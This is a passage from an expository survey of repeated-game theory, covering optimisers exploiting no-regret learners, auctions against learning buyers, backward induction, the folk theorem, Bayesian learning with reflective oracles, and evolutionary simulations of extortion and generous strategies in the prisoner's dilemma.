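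With only two actions, any no-regret learner has this protection automatically. The possible swaps are to replace all of one action with the other, or to exchange the two throughout. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements, so if neither replacement helps much, the exchange doesn't either.

The prisoner's dilemma has a Stackelberg value of only 1. Each time the learner cooperates, it earns at least 1 point less than it would have by defecting in that round. A no-regret learner therefore defects in almost every round, and an extortioner facing it would earn about 1 point a round. Extortion works against Press and Dyson's opponent because that opponent adjusts a rule for the whole repeated game instead of choosing each round's action separately. The score of each rule includes the extortioner's later reactions, so the opponent ends up cooperating.

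### A game that misleads the learner

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show that a no-regret learner can be vulnerable with three actions. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number related to γ.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom, the learner replies with Mid. If it commits to playing Top with probability p, it gets the following:

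| Chance of Top | Learner's best reply | Optimiser's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and 10/11 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is below 0 |
| Above 10/11 | Left | 0 |

At exactly 1/2 the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and Right gives the optimiser 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now let the optimiser play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for another 500. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner always plays the action with the highest running total and that ties go the optimiser's way. The totals develop like this:

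| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next | Optimiser's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | | 900 |

From round 501 on, Mid is the best reply in every round, but its total still includes the 500 points it would have lost in the first half. That total catches up with Right's only when the game ends. The optimiser collects 2 points in each of 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner. They let the small payoff for Left shrink as the game gets longer, and the average approaches 1.

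The learner gained 50 points from Left, lost them again and then earned 0 from Right, for a total of 0. No single action played in every round would have earned more, so its regret is zero. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 point each time it played Right if it had played Mid instead. Hartline explains that a learner with no swap regret avoids the trap because it keeps a separate record for each action it has played. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, and Mid leads in that record almost immediately.

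The learner gets 0, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome, so the optimiser's 900 points don't leave the learner worse off by that comparison. But the learner misses the chance to profit from the optimiser's switch to Bottom.

In a population, 500 rounds of Top would make Mid players extremely rare. They would be the fittest type from then on, but would need another 500 rounds to become as common as Right players. A steady supply of mutants would keep every type from becoming so rare and shorten this delay, so the plan should work less well against such a population.

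### Selling to a learner

Braverman and colleagues had already found this weakness in auctions. Their seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. In their example the value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. If the price is fixed and the buyer responds optimally, the seller earns at most 1/4 per round on average, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this. The most a seller could hope to earn per round is 1/2, the item's average value.

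Suppose there are 1,200 rounds and the buyer is mean-based, with a separate running total for each value. For the first 600 rounds, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and then charges 1. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps buying. When its value is 1/2, it gained 1/2 in each free round and now loses 1/2 in each round, so its total for bidding stays positive until the end. When its value is 1/4, it loses three times as fast as it gained, and stops after about 200 rounds at price 1. The seller therefore makes 200 sales in rounds 601 to 800 and about 200 more in the last 400 rounds, and earns 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

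The seller can do even better by offering several bids, each free at first and overpriced later. If the seller times these changes correctly, the buyer takes the item in every round but keeps almost no surplus, so the seller can bring revenue arbitrarily close to 600. Braverman and colleagues prove that a single auction of this kind works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers.

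This requires buyers to consider bidding more than the item is worth to them. If they never do, the seller does best by charging winners their own bid and lowering the minimum price over time, which brings in 350 in the example.

Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who pays 1 for something worth 1/2 is less foolish than it looks, because it cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They also describe a better algorithm, in which a buyer with a value of 1/2 checks whether it would have done better by behaving as it does when its value is 1/4. In the example, that would have meant dropping out around round 800. A seller facing a buyer who makes such comparisons cannot earn more than the best fixed price would bring, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

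Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, studied a learner bidding against an optimiser in auctions where the higher bidder pays its own bid. If the learner's value is fixed and public, the optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. If the value is private and varies, the optimiser can earn much more in some auctions.

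### Finding the best plan

In the 2-by-3 game, the optimiser's plan is easy to find. For general games, Deng and colleagues reduce finding the plan to a control problem. The learner's running totals are nearly all the optimiser needs to predict the learner's next action, and each move by the optimiser changes those totals in a known direction. The best plan is the most profitable path through the space of totals, but Deng and colleagues leave open how to compute it.

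Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that no efficient method finds a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science. Any method whose running time grows only as a power of the game's length will, in some games, fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every road has length 1 or 2, into a game. A nearly optimal plan for the game would give a nearly shortest tour, which is hard to find, so the plan must be hard to find too.

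*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that letting the optimiser randomise doesn't help. In the paper's games, the optimiser has to prepare an option before it can profit from it, and preparing incompatible options limits its reward. Choosing which options to prepare amounts to finding a large set of points in a network such that no two are connected, which is also a hard problem.

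These are worst-case results, and the number of actions in the games used in the proofs grows with the number of rounds. They don't rule out good plans for small games or auctions, where researchers have found efficient methods. An optimiser who cannot find the best plan can still compute its Stackelberg mixture and earn about V.

Zero-sum games are easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimiser gets close to the best possible total by best-responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round. However, the optimiser can win little beyond V. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) found in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that the best plan against a replicator learner that starts with m equally likely actions is to play one constant mixture. Over the entire game, this mixture earns at most ln(m)/η more in total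 than V per round would. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) explains that the learner's regret caps the surplus, and that how much an optimiser can collect within that cap depends on the game and the learner's update rule.

### What the optimiser has to know

The optimiser needs to know the learner's payoffs to plan the switch from Top to Bottom. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimiser who knows only its own payoffs. It can try different mixtures and watch the replies, but the number of rounds this takes depends on the learner. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that against a learner with no swap regret, the optimiser can find a nearly optimal Stackelberg mixture in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds grows exponentially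 with the number of the optimiser's actions, so these learners can be the hardest to learn about even though they are the easiest to exploit once their payoffs are known.

An accurate simulator of the learner brings the number of rounds back down, but unreliable information is less useful. Suppose an optimiser has a prediction of the learner's payoffs that may be wrong. Handina and colleagues prove that, in some games, no method can guarantee against every no-regret learner that the optimiser gets both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. Checking the prediction can also take as long as finding a good mixture without it.

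The optimiser also has to know when the game will end. In the 2-by-3 game, if play stops after round 550, the optimiser has earned nothing. If play continues past round 1,000, the learner soon switches to Mid, and the optimiser then loses 2 points a round by playing Bottom. To repeat the plan, it would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 points in each, before Left took the lead again. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites a similar finding for repeated contracts, where uncertainty about the end can reduce the advantage of the player who manipulates the learner.

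### How a learner can protect itself

A learner with no swap regret limits the optimiser to about the Stackelberg value V per round in any two-player game without private information. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that no weaker condition guarantees this limit. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more in total than it would at V per round. Having no swap regret doesn't push the optimiser below V, so the optimiser keeps the advantage of committing first.

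An optimiser can earn more than the Stackelberg value even against a learner that forgets old rounds. In a 3-by-3 game from *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026), the learner has low regret over every stretch of rounds, however recent. An optimiser that changes its action each time the learner settles on a single action earns nearly 1/2 per round, while the Stackelberg value is 1/3.

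Algorithms with no swap regret protect the learner, but they learn more slowly. With N actions and T rounds, the usual bound on total regret grows as √(T ln N), whereas Mansour and colleagues give √(TN ln N) for a standard algorithm with no swap regret. With 100 actions the second bound is ten times as large, so the learner needs about 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee per round. Even a small remaining regret can let the optimiser get more than the Stackelberg value. Hartline describes a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner gains only ε from choosing the right action. If ε is 0.01 and the learner's average regret is 0.005, the optimiser can still get 0.5 a round.

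Protecting a learner from exploitation is even harder when it has private information. Mansour and colleagues show that a learner whose payoffs depend on a private type, such as a buyer's value, can remain exploitable even if it has no swap regret for each type separately. They define a stronger measure of regret and show that a learner with no regret by this measure is protected, but their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of types. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that having no regret by this measure is also necessary for protection, provided that no type is too rare.

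Protecting each learner from manipulation separately may not protect a group. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match the optimiser's choice of 0 or 1, and the optimiser scores when the learners' choices differ. Both learners use a standard algorithm with no swap regret, but the optimiser can still manipulate them jointly.

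Budgets create another difficulty, because a learner who spends now may lack money for a better opportunity later, and one who saves may wait for an opportunity that never comes. No algorithm with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, but Fikioris and colleagues constructed an efficient one that limits any optimiser to the budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, plus a total gain that grows only as √T. It also learns to respond well to an opponent who plays the same mixed strategy for long periods. The algorithm has to randomise, since in some games an optimiser can exploit any deterministic learner. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, an optimiser who can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round instead of half of them.

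## Proofs: when both players reason about each other

An optimiser can plan against a learning algorithm because the algorithm does not plan. When both players plan, each player's best move depends on what the other expects, and extra reasoning can leave both worse off.

### Backward induction

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best plan against tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round. If both players reason this way, both defect in round ten and earn 28 each. A player who expects this can earn 30 by also defecting in round nine. If both do that, they earn 26 each. Each time, a player gains 2 points by being the only one to start defecting a round earlier, but both lose 2 points if they both do it. This continues until both defect in all ten rounds and earn 10 each.

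Backward induction reaches the same result by starting from the end. In round ten, defection earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which the other could respond. Both will therefore defect in round ten regardless of what happened before. A move in round nine can't change that, so defection is best in round nine too, and the argument repeats back to round one. It works for any number of rounds, as long as both players know the number.

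This reasoning also requires a lot of knowledge. To defect in round nine, a player must know that the other is rational and will defect in round ten. To defect in round eight, it must also know that the other player knows the same about it, and each earlier round adds another layer. A fact that holds at every such layer is common knowledge. Selection can destroy cooperation without any of this knowledge. Nachbar (1989) simulated the finite game in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* and found that cooperation eventually died out, though some could survive for long periods.

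### A small doubt about the opponent

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a little uncertainty is enough to stop the unravelling. One player, Row, is probably rational, but the other, Column, thinks there is a small chance, δ, that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Row knows which is true.

If a rational Row defects after Column has cooperated, it reveals that it is rational, because tit-for-tat never does that. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. That one defection earns Row at most 4 points more than mutual defection would, and Row gains nothing further over mutual defection afterwards.

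If Row imitates tit-for-tat instead, Column has a reason to keep cooperating. Suppose Column cooperates until Row first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Compared with mutual defection, Column earns 2 points more per round if Row can only play tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 point in total if Row is rational. With 100 rounds left and a 10 per cent chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, Column expects to gain at least 19 points. Row benefits too, since a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent.

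With the standard payoffs, the inequality that Kreps and colleagues derive makes Row certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/δ rounds remain. Some equilibria still include avoidable defections by Column. If we set aside every equilibrium that another one improves on for both players, defection can occur only in the last 3 + 6/δ rounds:

| Column's chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat | Final rounds in which defection is possible |
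|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15 |
| 1/10 | 63 |
| 1/100 | 603 |

These numbers don't depend on the length of the game. With a 1 per cent doubt and 10,000 rounds, the players cooperate for at least the first 9,397. In a ten-round game, the formula guarantees no cooperation unless the doubt exceeds 6/7, but Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. Even if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last nine rounds, although Column's best plan would be to defect only in the last.

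Even if Column knows that Row is rational, Row plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Column acts as if fooled because it earns more that way. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of knowledge. Cooperation lasts until near the end of the game as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge.

The kind of doubt matters more than its size. If Column suspected that Row might always defect, backward induction would still lead both to defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Some equilibria then include long cooperation, but others do not. If only one player has this doubt, both defect throughout. Column's suspicion that Row might play tit-for-tat has a stronger effect because it gives Row a reputation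 worth protecting.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

### The folk theorem

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it can't be used if nobody knows which round that will be. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w, and that both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. Continuing to cooperate earns an expected total of 3/(1 − w), while defecting now earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is therefore a best reply if w is at least 1/2. At w = 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average.

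The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, generalises this. If the players care enough about future rounds, an equilibrium can produce the average payoffs of any mixture of the four outcomes that gives each player more than 1. In the proof, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves, and the same threat of permanent defection deters any departure from it.

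In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes steady cooperation at 3 points each and, with either player as the extortioner, the split of 3.73 and 1.91 between a factor-3 extortioner and an unconditional cooperator. A player's average can be anywhere between 1 and 13/3. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and neither does their skill at reasoning, since both players are making a best reply in every one of these equilibria. This is a practical problem for artificial agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note that agents optimising independently often end up in poor equilibria such as mutual defection. The agents they trained reached cooperation by trying to extort each other.

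### Learning to predict each other

An equilibrium requires each player to predict the other correctly, and the folk theorem assumes they can. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether players can learn to do so during the game. Their players know their own payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the opponent's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round and plays a best reply to them. Beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. If both players' beliefs meet this condition, their forecasts become accurate and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

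The grain of truth can be very small. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the latest move, divided by the probability the player's overall forecast gave that move. As with population shares under the replicator equation, no weight can rise above 1. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, its total predictive advantage over the overall forecast, measured in natural logarithms, therefore can't exceed ln(1/w). For a starting weight of one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9 over the entire game.

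But accurate prediction doesn't ensure cooperation. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses prisoner's dilemma players who consider only strategies that cooperate until a planned date, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The two extremes are a player who never defects first and one who always defects. If the game lasts ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), a player who gives probability q to facing the first type and 1 − q to the second gains 16q − (1 − q) by cooperating instead of defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 1/17.

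If both players start with a belief above 1/17, they cooperate for as long as the game lasts. If both start below it, they always defect, and after one round each is convinced that it was right about the other. Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds in both cases. The threshold is the same as in the ten-round replicator example, but here it applies to a belief instead of a population share.

Players also learn only about situations that occur during play. Two players who defect in every round can predict each other perfectly without finding out how the other would have responded to cooperation.

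### Nachbar's objection

The grain of truth is hard to obtain. Leike and colleagues point out that just adding tit-for-tat to the strategies in their example removes it, because the best reply to the wider beliefs is then a strategy that those beliefs don't include. Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem is widespread.

The 1996 version of the paper illustrates it with matching pennies. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if both show the same side of a coin, and loses a point otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal chances. Suppose each player gives some weight to each of three possibilities: the other tosses a fair coin every round, always plays heads, or always plays tails.

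If the mismatcher shows heads in round one, the matcher rules out "always tails" and plays heads from then on. The mismatcher reasons likewise and plays the opposite of whatever the matcher showed first. Neither rule is among the three strategies the players consider possible. If both start with heads, the matcher wins the first round, but then it keeps playing heads while the mismatcher plays tails, so it loses every later round. After the first tails, the matcher concludes that the mismatcher must be tossing a coin. It considers no other strategy that fits, so it never corrects this mistake. Every move is equally good against a coin-tosser, so the matcher has no reason to stop playing heads.

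Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. For any deterministic plan the matcher might adopt, the mismatcher has a plan that beats it in every round. If the matcher could learn to recognise that winning plan, its own plan would not be a best reply, because it would keep losing when it could switch. So a matcher whose plan is a best reply must have beliefs that prevent it from learning the winning plan. But the winning plan is the matcher's own with heads and tails exchanged, so it is just as simple. Beliefs that allow for one and exclude the other already favour one outcome before play begins. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic plan it might produce is one too.

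Nachbar calls a set of strategies neutral if it avoids this kind of favouritism. One example is the set of all strategies below some level of complexity. The theorem applies to matching pennies at any level of patience, and to many other games if players are impatient enough. It doesn't apply to an impatient player in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is best for that player whatever they believe about the opponent. Norman (2022) gives a partial reply in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. Players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies in the set, and this weaker requirement is consistent in a class of games that includes coordination games.

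### Foster and Young's objection

Unlike Nachbar's argument, which concerns beliefs, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) assumes nothing about what players believe or how they update their beliefs. The players don't know each other's payoffs. In the paper's version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on the coins, such as an ice cream for two heads or a milkshake for two tails, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

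If the matcher is certain to play tails, a mismatcher who predicts well will play heads. But a matcher who predicts well would have foreseen that and played heads too. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A rational player randomises only when its two options have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 for two heads, 1 for two tails and −1 otherwise. It is indifferent only if it forecasts heads with probability 2/4.02, about 0.4975. Its forecast depends on the moves so far, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts equals the one needed for indifference is zero.

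This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Patient players could follow more complicated plans, but Foster and Young show that good prediction would still force both to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence. When the uncertainty about payoffs is small, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. The result holds with probability one for zero-sum games in which every equilibrium mixes all the actions. For other games with normally distributed payoff uncertainty, it holds with positive probability, because the payoffs might happen to resemble those of such a game.

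The proof assumes perfect optimisation. It does not rule out randomising without an exact tie by a player willing to lose a thousandth of a point. An observer may also see nothing wrong, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can match the equilibrium even when the players predict each other badly. Fictitious play produces this pattern in matching pennies.

### Reflective oracles

Researchers in AI theory approached the grain-of-truth problem by treating players as programs. A player that considers every computable strategy usually has to be more powerful than any of them, so its own strategy falls outside that set, and two such players can't represent each other. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving all programs access to the same reflective oracle, a device that answers whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with probability greater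 than p.

This could lead to a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random with equal chances, so the program outputs each half the time. The oracle may randomise only when p exactly equals the program's probability of outputting 1, or when the program might never finish. The set of programs that can consult the oracle contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that set.

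In matching pennies, each player's program queries the oracle about whether heads is worth more than tails. If one player's answer were predictable, the other would exploit it and make the answer wrong. The answers are consistent only if both options are equally good and the oracle breaks the tie at random with the equilibrium probabilities. The oracle thus does the randomising that ordinary optimisers have no reason to do.

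In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on games whose rules the players don't know. They give a corrected solution, in which Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to approximate Nash equilibrium if their beliefs cover the oracle-based strategies.

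When players don't know the game, a grain of truth in their beliefs doesn't guarantee that they reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails and a mismatcher who always plays heads. Each could win every round by adapting to the other. But each starts out almost certain that any departure from its habit will bring zero reward for ever, so neither tries anything else or discovers its mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this by making players explore. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all players do this, they converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, though they don't always choose the best reply to their beliefs.

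Both solutions assume a shared oracle that no ordinary program can implement. An algorithm can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually become correct, but it can't determine when they have. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a solution to the players' circular beliefs, with the selected solution known to all players. The players therefore start with a shared way of breaking ties. Nachbar wanted a theory of learning that didn't need this kind of prior coordination. The oracle also doesn't favour cooperation, since mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is as consistent as mutual cooperation.

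### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that many learning-aware agents, which take into account how their actions change what the other player learns, implicitly assume that the other player isn't doing the same. Each of their own agents uses a single model to predict the opponent's moves, the rest of the environment and its own future actions. An agent's choice can then give it information about what a similar agent will do.

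The simplest case is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability r. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is 3r. If it defects, its expected payoff is r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when r is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. For exact copies r = 1, so the agent cooperates even without future rounds, threats or reputation.

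A standard game theorist would reject this calculation because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting earns more whatever the other does. The calculation uses evidential decision theory, which considers what an action indicates about the world, including the other player's choice. The game theorist uses causal decision theory, which counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and partly because it fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together. Cooperation between copies therefore depends on the decision rule, since an agent with the same self-model and a causal rule would still defect.

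Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's strategy is the best given its beliefs, including those about how its own behaviour correlates with that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents are also right about those correlations. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, and to an embedded equilibrium under additional conditions. The agents must also give every action a nonzero probability in advance, because otherwise they couldn't work out what taking it would imply.

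The paper's MUPI framework supplies the grain of truth by giving agents beliefs over all computable "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings. The prior favours universes with shorter descriptions, so it leans towards similarity between agents, because one program can describe two similar players more briefly than two separate programs can. To let agents predict each other, the framework either extends reflective oracles or uses a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which can reason about agents that use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, but the agents are still mathematical idealisations.

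This kind of cooperation is only as safe as the agent's estimate of similarity. An agent that estimates r at 80 per cent expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the other player reasons causally, that player defects and the first agent gets 0.

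## Population simulations: what selection does to extortion

In a population under selection, copies of a strategy also meet each other, but the players don't reason about their resemblance. These meetings are bad for an extortioner, and they become more frequent as it spreads.

### Winning every match and still dying out

Two extortioners end up defecting for good, as noted earlier. For an extortion factor of 3, the table gives the long-run score per round of the strategy on the left:

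| | Against always-defect | Against the extortioner | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.5 | 1.45 | 3 |

Suppose a large population consists of extortioners, with share x, and win-stay lose-shift players. An extortioner averages x + 2.36(1 − x), and a win-stay lose-shift player averages 1.45x + 3(1 − x), which is higher for every x. When extortioners are rare, they score about 2.36, while win-stay lose-shift players score about 3, mostly against one another. When extortioners are common, they mostly meet each other and score about 1, while win-stay lose-shift players score about 1.45 against them. Extortioners therefore die out, even though they outscore win-stay lose-shift players in every match between the two.

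Unconditional cooperators can't drive out extortioners, who spread among them until they make up 4/9 of the population. At that point both types earn about 2.52 points, less than the 3 everyone earned before the extortioners arrived.

### Adami and Hintze's simulations

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested the same effect with a different zero-determinant strategy. Their main example, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), is an equalizer that holds every opponent, including its own copies, to 2 points a round. It beats win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 against one another. Under the replicator equation, the equalizer dies out whatever the starting mixture of the two.

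Their simulated population had 1,024 agents, each playing eight others chosen at random. A Moran process replaced 0.1 per cent of the agents at each step, so a pair played about 500 rounds on average. The average of 40 runs followed much the same course as the equation, whether equalizers started at 40 or 60 per cent.

In a second set of simulations, every agent started as an equalizer, and each of its probabilities had a 1 per cent chance of mutating to a random value. The populations evolved towards a cooperative strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). Without mutation, the equalizer would have beaten this strategy, because the equalizer earns 2.125 against the cooperative strategy, which earns 2.11 against itself. But most mutants of an equalizer are not equalizers, and the original does badly against many of them. At other mutation rates, the equalizer evolves into a defecting strategy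 instead.

The second experiment is a weaker test of what an equalizer can enforce. The process replaced agents ten times as fast, so pairs played only about 50 rounds. This equalizer changes its move so rarely that an opponent's average payoff over 50 rounds can differ from 2 by as much as 2 points.

For extortioners, Adami and Hintze relied on the payoffs: in a large population, any strategy that earns more than 1 against them can invade.

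An extortioner or equalizer could avoid this problem by recognising others of its type. Adami and Hintze calculated what happens if equalizers carry a tag, cooperate with others that have it and play as before against everyone else. Tagged equalizers earn 3 against each other. Against always-defect they earn 0.75 while the defector earns 2, but they still take over if they start above 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors also cooperate among themselves, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. Opponents could copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expect it to lead to an arms race and give only a temporary advantage.

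### A stepping stone to cooperation

Extortion can help cooperation get started even if the extortion itself doesn't last. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the game differs from the standard prisoner's dilemma only in a lower reward for exploiting a cooperator. Players in their finite populations were more likely to copy those who earned more, and sometimes switched strategy at random.

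When only always-defect and win-stay lose-shift were available, the populations mostly defected, whatever their size. A lone win-stay lose-shift player among defectors earns 0.5 a round, while the defectors earn at least 1. Adding extortioners with a factor of 2 changed the outcome in larger populations. Extortioners and defectors earn 1 from each other and from their own kind, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance. Win-stay lose-shift can then invade, because it earns more from extortioners than extortioners earn from each other.

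Tit-for-tat has the same effect, so extortion isn't the only way out of defection. A strategy can help a population move from defection to cooperation if it does no worse than a defector among defectors and gives cooperators some reward. How secure the cooperation is afterwards depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, a defector among win-stay lose-shift players earns 2.5 on the shifted scale, while the others earn 3. With the standard payoffs, the defector also earns 3, so defectors can drift back in.

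In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, then blocked all mutants close to extortion to measure its effect. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and they fell most in large populations, which almost never reached cooperation without extortioners. When extortioners were allowed, the populations moved in a cycle. Extortioners replaced selfish strategies by drift and gave way to cooperative ones, then unconditional cooperators drifted in and selfish strategies exploited them.

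### Very small populations and slow ones

Extortion can persist in very small populations. Suppose one mutant among M − 1 extortioners gives in and earns a surplus of s over the mutual-defection payoff from each of them. Each extortioner earns a surplus of χs from the mutant, where χ is the extortion factor, and none from its other matches. The mutant therefore has a higher average payoff only if M − 1 is greater than χ. Against factor-3 extortioners, the population must be at least five. In a population of two, the extortioner has no other matches and always earns more than the mutant.

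Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund report that win-stay lose-shift always earns more than extortioners when the population size M meets the same condition, M > 1 + χ. They also ran simulations, each with ten million mutants that could have any memory-one strategy. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. Larger populations moved towards strategies like win-stay lose-shift and earned more on average.

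Extortion can also persist in large populations if the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. But an extortioner whose opponents always cooperate could earn more by defecting. With an extortion factor of 3, it earns 3.73 from them, while a defector would earn 5. If its population switches to defection, the opponents stop cooperating.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied this with 80 simulated hosts, each carrying 25 symbionts, organisms that live inside the host. All began as unconditional cooperators. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by defecting, but the hosts later evolved extortion and made the symbionts cooperate. The hosts ended up with over 90 per cent of the surplus.

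Biologists call this advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect. The hosts change too slowly to give up extortion for short-term gains, which has the same effect as the commitment that Press and Dyson assumed but requires no planning. The published runs compare only equal speeds and a 500-fold difference, so they don't show how large a difference in speed extortion requires.

### Why generous strategies resist invasion

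Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous strategies, which do the opposite of extortion. A generous strategy cooperates fully with a partner who does the same. In the zero-determinant version described earlier, its payoff always falls short of 3 by g times as much as its opponent's does, where g is greater than 1. It therefore never outscores an opponent, but it can still be very hard to displace.

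Suppose a mutant earns 3 − d against each generous resident, and the resident earns 3 − gd. A lone mutant loses d in every match, while each resident loses gd in only one of its N − 1 matches and earns 3 in the rest. The mutant therefore earns less on average than a resident when g is less than N − 1.

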